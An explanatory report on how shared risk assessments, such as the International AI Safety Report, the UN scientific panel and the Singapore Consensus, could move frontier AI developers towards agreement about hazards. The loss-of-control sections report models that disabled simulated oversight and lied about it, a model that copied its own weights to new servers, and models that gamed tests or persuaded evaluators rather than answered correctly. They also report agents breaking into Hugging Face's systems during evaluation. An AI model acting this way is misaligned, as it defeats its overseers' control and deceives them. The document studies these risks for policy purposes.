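# Shared scientific risk assessments and agreement about hazards among AI developers

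## What AI developers disagree about and how a shared assessment could help

A shared scientific risk assessment is an account of a hazard that several rival or independent parties help write, review or supply with evidence. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and its risk is how likely and how severe that harm is. Governments have used such assessments for decades on problems that cross borders. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to gather knowledge and publish it in a form that helps decision-makers. They count companies as decision-makers and exclude advice that experts give in private.

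AI has a few new assessments of this kind, including the International AI Safety Report. Many of the decisions they might inform are made by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies compete, and they disagree about the dangers of what they build, which include misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, such as a cyberattack. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

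### Where the developers stand in late 2026

The leading developers mostly name the same dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption; Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of defence against misuse and misalignment, from closed-off test environments during research to monitoring after release. The differences show up in the detail of each company's safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the work of a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, compares those documents as they stood in early June 2026:

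| Developer | Misuse | Misalignment and loss of control | Harm that counts as catastrophic or severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Cyber offence and manipulation appear in its legal-compliance framework, but not in its scaling policy | "Sabotage and loss of control", in two tiers | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in the compliance framework; existential threats or global destabilisation in the scaling policy |
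| OpenAI | Part of three tracked categories of capability | Tests of whether a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation | AI that can do AI research, with stealth and awareness of its own situation as an earlier warning sign | "Severe" and "significant but not severe", without numbers |
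| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Two loss-of-control outcomes, in a field that Meta regards as nascent | Outcomes described in words for each domain |
| xAI | Malicious use, with threat models for biological and chemical weapons only | One of its two main risks | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Z.ai (China) | A national pledge to assess abuse of frontier systems | No framework of its own | None published |

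So two companies can both promise to prevent catastrophe while one means fifty deaths and the other means thousands. Z.ai is silent on loss of control, but official Chinese guidance asks developers to "strictly prevent" loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, in language as strong as any in the American documents. The company has not published how it would apply that guidance to its own models, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described its deference to government as "complete passivity".

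An outsider can compare which risks the companies list, but can't tell from any of this how likely each company thinks the harm is. The Future of Life Institute looked for quantitative limits on the risk of an alignment or control failure and found none published by Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the disagreement about likelihood is therefore hidden from the public.

Competing AI developers have found it easier to agree on slowing down than on how to do it. Amodei's September essay called for slower gains in capability, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, both responded favourably. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise favours "pacing the frontier" through collective action among labs together with government intervention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then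 proposed principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei also still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Evidence, readings and interests

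AI developers disagree partly because they have seen different evidence. Each developer tests models that nobody outside the company has used. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level at which its own rules call for a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. Rivals couldn't have run that test because they didn't have the model, so a rival with a lower estimate of the risk that month had less evidence and wasn't necessarily careless.

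People can also interpret the same evidence differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years, models went from hardly being able to write one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies, a pace he thinks political institutions can't match. Someone who accepts that history but considers only what today's models can do could be much less alarmed. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper with authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found significant disagreement even among experts and warned that it might worsen as the effects of AI grow. They added that the field had no widely accepted account of where AI development was heading, which made it difficult to prepare for dangers before they appeared.

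Developers also differ in their values and commercial interests. Suppose two companies agree that a planned model carries a 5% chance of some disaster. The first considers the disaster 50 times as bad as delaying, so it should delay whenever the probability exceeds 2%. The second considers it ten times as bad and will delay only above 10%, so it goes ahead while the first waits. The second company may sincerely believe that delay does serious harm (Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first), or it may want to please investors. Karpf raises the commercial point against Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's judgement, winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

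A shared assessment can help most directly when companies disagree because they have different evidence, since it can show each company what the others have found. It can also resolve some disagreements about how to interpret evidence, where the dispute is about method, such as whether a test was fair or whether a trend has a known cause. It can do little about disagreements over values, except make them harder to present as disagreements about the size of the risk. A company that has publicly accepted the 5% estimate can no longer defend its plans by disputing that number.

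The categories overlap. A company that stands to lose a year of revenue has a reason to judge a worrying test contrived, and outsiders cannot tell that kind of doubt from honest doubt.

### Why good evidence can widen a gap

Evidence that both sides accept often fails to bring their views together, at least at first, even when both use Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising a probability).

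Take some definite claim about a hazard, say that a company's next model will try to disable its own monitoring. A doubtful company gives the claim 1% and a worried company gives it 30%. As odds, those are 1 to 99 and 30 to 70. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A test result that would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true, and 20% of the time if it were false, has a ratio of 3. Each company then multiplies its odds by the ratio:

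new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the doubtful company, odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or about 3%. For the worried company, odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, or about 56%. Both companies read the evidence the same way and updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates grew from 29 to 53 percentage points.

| Likelihood ratio | Doubtful company | Worried company | Gap in percentage points |
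| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no information) | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 56.3% | 53 |
| 15 | 13.2% | 86.5% | 73 |
| 231 | 70% | 99% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% | 9 |

The gap peaks near a ratio of 15 and returns to its starting size at 231, so only evidence stronger than that leaves the companies closer, in percentage points, than they began. Measured in odds, the gap stays the same, with the worried company's odds about 42 times the doubtful company's in every row. A widening gap after a joint study therefore doesn't show that the study failed. Both companies moved in the same direction, and if each has a threshold for action, say 2%, even the modest result with a ratio of 3 raises the doubtful company's estimate above it.

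The two companies could also disagree about the ratio. Suppose the worried company assigns a test result a ratio of 10, while the doubtful company assigns it a ratio of 1 because it thinks the scenario was so artificial that any model would have misbehaved. The worried company goes to 81% and the doubtful one stays at 1%. If the doubtful company is instead reassured because the monitoring caught the model misbehaving, it might assign a ratio of one half and fall to 0.5%. The same finding would then have moved the two companies in opposite directions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

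More evidence of the same type won't resolve this disagreement. After three independent results like the first, the worried company's estimate is 99.8%, while the doubtful company, still multiplying by 1, remains at 1%. Arguing about the test itself would help. The two could rerun it without the artificial instruction and see whether the behaviour persists. Better still, they could agree before anyone runs it what each possible result would mean. This seems to be the most valuable thing joint work can do about differences in interpretation, and it is quite different from circulating findings.

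A company's response to a finding also depends on how much it trusts the source. Suppose a finding is certain to appear if the hazard is real and has one chance in a thousand of appearing if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The doubtful company suspects, with 10% probability, that the people behind the finding would have announced it whether or not the hazard was real. The chance of seeing the announcement when there is no hazard is then about 10%, so the ratio drops to just under 10, and the company ends up assigning the hazard a probability of 9% instead of 91%. No laboratory result can raise the ratio above 10 while that suspicion remains. Lowering the suspicion to 1% raises the ratio to about 91 and the company's estimate to 48%. Having people the company trusts write and check an assessment can therefore matter more than running another round of experiments.

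### Four ways an assessment can work

The simplest way a shared assessment could help is by giving a company information it didn't have. Secrecy is an obstacle, but a reviewer trusted by the owner of the evidence can get around some of it. Anthropic's scaling policy, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, calls for an outside reviewer when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version has significant redactions. The reviewer sees a copy with only the legally necessary cuts and comments on the analysis, including any disagreements with it. This gives rivals the judgement of someone who has read the secret material, without disclosing the material itself.

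An assessment can also give people a common vocabulary. Even a single company can define the same term in two ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements, warns that the company's older Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Anthropic's two documents differ in the same way. Ho and colleagues proposed that an international commission on AI should begin with a conceptual framework, as the equivalent body for biodiversity did, so that separate studies could fit together. A common vocabulary doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but it lets two companies find out whether they disagree about that, which they can't do while one is estimating the chance of fifty deaths and the other the chance of thousands.

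A shared assessment could also help by letting each developer know what the others have concluded. The Future of Life Institute observes that the companies' calls for a possible pause all depend on several well-resourced developers, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. Suppose that six companies have each privately concluded that a hazard is serious, and each would slow down if it believed that the other five agreed. They all continue at the same pace because none knows what the others think. A document that all six endorse in public can give them that knowledge and lead them to slow down, even if no company changes its estimate of the risk. But a rival that accepts the hazard may still not stop, so the companies would also need some way to check that the others were stopping.

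Finally, an assessment can strengthen the people inside a company who were already concerned. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override that group. An internal team's warning that a model is too risky is harder to dismiss when a document endorsed by outside experts and rival companies supports it. There is little published evidence of this effect, because such arguments happen in private. Amodei does describe a related one. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice at Anthropic drew them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but his account is plausible because companies that compete for scarce staff have a reason to care what the staff believe about risk.

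### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Most assessments don't accomplish much of this. Researchers who study environmental assessments have spent a long time on why some matter and others sink. Cash, Clark and Alcock, working with others, compared water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Their group's answer, which Cash and colleagues published in 2003 and a volume edited by Mitchell and colleagues extended in 2006, is that assessments gain influence when their users find them relevant, credible and legitimate. (The researchers' own word for relevance is "salience".)

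*From regional climate models to usable information* briefly defines the three ideas. Information is relevant if it bears on its users' decisions. It is credible if it meets accepted scientific standards. It is legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and unbiased, and considered the values and interests of those it affects.

Clark and colleagues at first expected the content of the reports to explain most of the difference in influence. Midway through the research, they concluded that in almost every case influence depended instead on the process around the report, including who took part, who argued with whom, and who learned what before and after publication. They also came to treat the three qualities as judgements made by particular users, so one audience can see an assessment as legitimate while another sees it as rigged. Some farmers in Zimbabwe used seasonal rainfall forecasts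 in their planting decisions while others did not. Projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawai'i, although they contributed to slower changes there.

This work is qualitative, and the researchers say they chose their cases to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. They think an assessment apparently needs enough of all three qualities to be influential, but that having them doesn't guarantee influence. Still, the finding fits the arithmetic above fairly well. A user who doubts an assessment's credibility assigns its findings a low likelihood ratio, and a user who doubts its legitimacy suspects that its authors would have announced the same result whatever the evidence showed.

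Clark and colleagues also report that steps which improve one quality often damage another, and this looks like the central difficulty for AI. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that develop them. Including them makes the assessment more technically credible, but a critic like Karpf, who asks whether the industry should police itself at all, will trust it less. If they are excluded, the companies can reply that the assessment's authors have never worked with a frontier model. Including members from many countries raises a similar problem. Ho and colleagues thought that broad representation might make it harder for a commission to reach any meaningful consensus, and they doubted that a broadly political body could build scientific consensus effectively. They also noted that there was little research to summarise. A recent IPCC assessment drew on some 14,000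 papers, while the study of advanced AI risk had no comparable literature when they wrote in 2023.

International relations scholars have long argued that governments tend to assume other governments release information to gain an advantage, and Clark and colleagues take this point seriously. The suspicion is, if anything, more reasonable among companies that sell competing products. The same scholars allow an exception when decision makers recognise that their own welfare depends heavily on what others do and that they don't understand the problem well. This exception fairly describes a frontier developer worried about loss of control.

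### Four outcomes

An assessment can succeed at one thing and fail at another, so judging whether it worked requires separate evidence for each of four outcomes.

- Agreement on what to study means that the parties name the same open questions as worth answering. A joint list of research priorities is evidence of it. Sceptics and pessimists can both sign such a list, and a signature reveals almost nothing about their estimates.
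- Agreement on likelihood means that their probabilities for a defined harm have come closer together, or that they accept the same range. This requires estimates from before and after, which companies rarely publish. As the worked example showed, parties can also learn a great deal from shared evidence and end up further apart in percentage points.
- Agreement on what to do means that they endorse the same measure under the same conditions. A common call for caution falls short of this if each signatory has a different measure in mind.
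- Changed conduct means that a company does something it would not otherwise have done, such as holding back a model, paying for a safeguard or opening its records to outsiders.

These outcomes don't have to occur in order. Altman and Musk welcomed a call to slow down although the companies had published no common estimate of the danger. Developers can also reach one outcome and go no further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A rival could agree with this and still continue training without producing the documentation.

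Changed conduct is the hardest effect to credit to a shared assessment, because something else might have caused it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. This is a real change, but Anthropic committed to it voluntarily, in an essay by its chief executive. Crediting a shared assessment would require reason to think that the company would not have done it anyway.

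## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The *International AI Safety Report* is the longest-running shared assessment of frontier AI. It began at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a common evidence base on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has chaired the project throughout. His team released an interim report in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before a third summit in Paris.

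In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said in October 2025 that one edition a year was too slow. They released the first "key update" at the same time, a short document meant to cover the gap between editions. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. There appears to have been no key update since.

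### How the report is written

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report and decides its content together with a writing team of more than 30 people. Specialists outside the team comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio and the writers review the comments and incorporate those they think appropriate.

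Governments therefore can't veto individual sentences, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the authors make no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues add that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it, any individual writer or the chair. This lets the writers be frank, but it also means that nobody is committed to the findings. A company that reviewed a draft can reject them a week later without contradicting itself. Developers can learn from such a report, but they can't infer from it that their rivals have accepted the same conclusions.

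The report's writers come mostly from universities and nonprofits, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. The contributors include people who publicly disagree about where AI is heading. Sayash Kapoor, in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also senior advisers, have warned for years that AI could escape human control.

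Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the 2026 advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). The United States did not nominate anyone. It had supported the first edition of the report, but Bengio confirmed when the second came out that the American government had declined to back it.

American companies took part anyway. Eighteen industry organisations appear among the 2026 reviewers, and those that develop their own large models include Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon, France's Mistral or any developer from mainland China, though it doesn't show which companies declined an invitation and which never received one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report nevertheless uses models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot,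 Tencent, Z.ai and Mistral as examples of leading systems, so it describes these products without formal comments from their developers. Besides the Chinese government's nominee, two professors at Tsinghua University contributed as senior advisers. But the process lacks a way to hear from Chinese companies or persuade them.

### How the authors handle the dispute over loss of control

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think that even human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the split to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They review the evidence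 on each question without averaging the experts' estimates or picking a side.

As of December 2025, the evidence on capabilities came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, lost track of long assignments. The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. It also noted that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months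 since 2019.

A capable system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against people's intentions. One experiment shows how such a tendency can arise without anyone intending it. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In another experiment, training with human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It is unclear how far either result applies to much more capable systems.

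The third factor depends on people and covers the importance of the systems an AI works with, the resources it can reach, such as the internet or cloud computing, and its permissions. An agent with access to a cloud platform has far more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push companies towards wider access and lighter safeguards. Overall, they judge the evidence insufficient to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control.

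### Whether mapping a dispute narrows it

A breakdown like this contains no new evidence, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate by itself. What it can do is show the parties which evidence would. Suppose that all three conditions must hold for a loss of control:

chance of loss of control = chance of capability × chance of harmful tendency, given capability × chance of opportunity, given both

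With invented numbers, three companies might fill this in as follows.

| Company | Capability | Tendency | Opportunity | Overall | Overall once capability is certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts the capability | 7.5% | 60% | 60% | 2.7% | 36% |
| Doubts the tendency | 90% | 5% | 60% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Worried | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32.4% | 36% |

The two doubtful companies give the same overall figure and may think they agree. But if a new model plainly has the capability, the first company's estimate rises to 36%, in line with the worried company's, while the second's barely changes. Showing the second company more capable models would therefore be of little use, but it might respond to tests of how models behave when nobody has told them to pursue a goal at all costs.

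Bengio and colleagues give a breakdown into three factors, but they don't estimate any of them or report how many experts doubt each one. Readers learn why some experts are sceptical, but not which experiment would change the most sceptics' minds.

A survey cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, sets a precedent for doing this with numbers. It asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters how much AI would add to American productivity growth under different scenarios for AI progress. The great majority of the disagreement was within scenarios. People who assumed the same AI progress still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would have done little to bring their views together. A similar survey on loss of control could separate the three factors and include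 both developers' staff and outsiders. Repeating it would show whether views had converged.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. The vote to appoint them is usually a formality, but according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling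 differences of opinion.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The two assessments divide the work roughly as follows.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
| --- | --- | --- |
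| Authors | Writing team of over 30 under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Governments' part | 29 countries nominate reviewers | Vote on the membership; members act in a personal capacity |
| Subject | Emerging risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks in seven fields, excluding military uses |
| Disagreement among authors | Contributors may differ; the chair takes responsibility | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
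| United States | Declined to back it | Voted against; two of the members are American |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that AI companies largely design the methods by which they evaluate their own models' safety. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mainly receive whatever test data the companies choose to share. The panel concludes that without the kind of rigorous outside assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of AI safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". It adds that developers set the risk thresholds at which they hold models back, and that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds. Outside evaluators cannot use some promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, unless a company gives them deeper access than they usually get.

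A doubtful company should be careful about counting the panel's conclusion about goodwill as a second opinion, because the panel cites the 2026 safety report for it. Bengio leads both efforts, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel. Two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 3 would have a combined ratio of 9, but a finding that repeats an earlier one adds almost nothing. The overlap matters little for this claim, because anyone can read in the companies' published frameworks that they set their own thresholds. It would matter much more for a contested judgement about loss of control.

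The panel made such a judgement within three months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the panel published a brief on the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives Bengio's view that three conditions researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February report had set out the same three factors, so the panel already had a way to organise the new evidence.

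The map didn't produce agreement about the event. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They argue that this turns corporate misconduct into a technical puzzle and sidelines liability law, which already covers companies that cause harm. The panel had acknowledged neglect of basic cybersecurity on OpenAI's part and called this the default interpretation, but it considered the agents' goals the graver concern. Both sides broadly accept that the environment and the agents' behaviour each played a part, and disagree about which deserves attention. A test could resolve some of this disagreement by showing whether similar agents misbehave in a well-secured environment, but the two sides also disagree about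 whom to hold responsible, which no test will settle.

The bodies also define loss of control differently. The February report's definition applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the panel's brief requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People halted the Hugging Face breach, so it does not meet the first definition but might meet the second. A company therefore needs to know which definition is being used before it can tell whether it agrees with the science on loss of control.

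### Traces in what developers do

A company's review of a draft shows only that someone there read it. Two developments described in the 2026 edition aren't good evidence of the report's influence either. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but many of the leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish theirs, when the project had produced only its interim report. They also describe several developers that released models with extra safeguards, but those developers acted because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

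A citation in a company's framework or model report would be somewhat better evidence, though still weak. It would show that staff found the report useful for describing a risk, but the company might cite it for a definition and keep its thresholds unchanged. Stronger evidence would be a developer revising a threshold or adding a test and giving one of the report's findings as the reason, particularly if the change was expensive.

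The report most plausibly influences developers through European law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, so it matters to companies in a way that a scientific summary does not. Bengio chaired the working group that drafted the code's measures on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. They probably applied some of what they learned from one project to the other. But the same experts might have written much the same code without the report, so even this connection doesn't establish what the report added.

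The report has clearly influenced other assessors. The UN panel cites its accounts of the evidence dilemma and alignment failures, as well as the finding on company-run testing. A shared vocabulary is spreading among the people who evaluate developers, but this does not show whether the report has changed how developers evaluate themselves.

### Speed, authorship and scope

Critics say both bodies publish too slowly. The 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of its statements were soon out of date. In February, the report said that agents couldn't operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require, and by September the UN panel was examining a real break-in by agents. Benchmark scores become outdated even faster. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test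 of expert-level questions in many disciplines, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 74.2%, but the model could use tools, which makes the figures hard to compare exactly.

Bengio has responded with shorter documents, first the key updates and then the UN panel's thematic briefs, which get less review. The panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for the world leaders gathering in New York. Such a document reaches decision-makers while they still care, but the lighter review gives a developer who dislikes the conclusions an easy reason to discount them. It probably makes sense to use the quick documents to report what happened and leave judgements about likelihood to the slower ones, which more people have checked.

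Another complaint concerns who leads the work. Bengio is an advocate as well as an assessor. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the brief appeared, he told the council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the companies offered no convincing technical solutions. His co-chair, Ressa, is no more reserved, warning in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that humanity will miss out on AI's gains if the world stays on its present path. A company that suspects the chairs reached their conclusions in advance will discount their findings.

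The best reply to this is the text itself. The loss-of-control chapter gives the sceptics' reasons, states that the systems of the time could not cause such an outcome, and presents the laboratory results with their limitations. It would be unlikely to include all this if the chair had imposed his own views on the writing. Well-known sceptics also took part, although that does not mean they agreed, and Bengio still had final responsibility. The UN panel has less evidence to offer in its defence. Britain asked it in February to make its procedures public, and in October Tucker and colleagues were still complaining of its "structural opacity". They also questioned why the panel had chosen this incident, and AI agents, for its first brief. Publishing rules for choosing topics and recording dissent would answer much of this criticism with little effort.

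For 2026, Bengio's team narrowed the International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Critics who think these present harms matter most can reasonably see the change as a judgement about priorities. The team argues that careful synthesis helps most at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest, and that the UN panel covers the wider field. This argument is more convincing for governments, which can read both reports, than for people who already suspect that talk of future catastrophe crowds out everything else.

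The United States has backed neither assessment, which is a harder objection to answer because its government has the most power over frontier developers. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, and the United States hosted three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. American companies can still use the findings, as several did when they reviewed the safety report, but they have little reason to expect their government to treat either document as a standard.

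### Acting before the evidence is in

Both bodies exist to ease a problem they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may lock in useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues give examples of both risks. Some governments set thresholds for the computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate. Developers then made large gains by letting models use more computing power while they answer, which such thresholds don't count. Anyone who relied on the thresholds alone had acted early, and what they needed to measure then changed.

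The evidence may get worse while governments wait. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Outsiders are also falling behind. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which puts independent replication out of reach, and the companies use internal models more capable than any the public can examine. Time alone doesn't fix these problems, and waiting for the science to mature assumes that someone is able to do it.

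Researchers disagree about how much evidence AI policy should require. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should rest on rigorous evidence and should speed up the production of that evidence. The positions overlap, as both papers call on governments to make companies disclose more and to make independent research easier. Their lead authors, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, both belong to the 2026 safety report's writing group.

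The remaining disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. A disclosure rule is a fairly safe choice under uncertainty, because it imposes little burden if the hazard turns out to be small and supplies the missing evidence if it is large. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, though Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to say how useful they will be. But a rule that stops a training run is expensive if the hazard is small, and a company can sincerely ask for stronger evidence before accepting it.

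The developers that added safeguards against biological weapons have already faced a version of this choice, and in effect they required evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger. Doing so disrupted their business fairly little, since the safeguards affect a small share of what people ask a model to do and the models still went on sale. No similarly limited precaution exists yet for loss of control. If a developer can't rule out that its next model will work against its overseers, the cautious response may be to delay or abandon the model, and companies are likely to ask for much more evidence before they do that.

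## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

Developers that want more evidence before accepting costly precautions could at least agree on which evidence to look for. Singapore's government has brought scientists together twice to do this, and each meeting led to a list of research topics called the Singapore Consensus.

### Two meetings and a longer list

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, soon after the summit in Paris. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who also heads the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews (2025) that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". More than 100 people from 11 countries came to Singapore to show that they did. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the resulting topics into three areas:

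- Risk assessment is the work of measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. The topics include tests for dangerous capabilities, measurements precise enough for others to repeat, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without a risk of theft.
- Development is the work of building a system that people can trust. Engineers specify what it should do, design it to match, and verify that it does.
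- Control starts once the system exists. People monitor it and step in when it misbehaves. In 2025 this area also included tracking AI across society and helping institutions adapt to it.

Tegmark and colleagues left out policy research, and they warned that technical solutions alone wouldn't make AI safe.

The second meeting ran from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026* by IMDA, the Singaporean agency that helped organise the meeting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the new edition that July, made societal resilience a fourth area because a rise in misuse and malfunctions had shown that preventing harm wasn't enough. That area's topics include faster software patching, screening of commercial DNA orders and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents.

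The 2026 edition came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It has ten principles, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. For each principle, it describes what governments ask for and which technical practices companies already use. The principles come closer to agreement on what to do, since a principle like least privilege is advice to developers rather than a research question. But the advice is loose enough that a company can endorse least privilege and still decide for itself how much access a task needs. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles is uneven, and that managing many agents at once is still a research problem.

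### How the organisers arrived at a consensus

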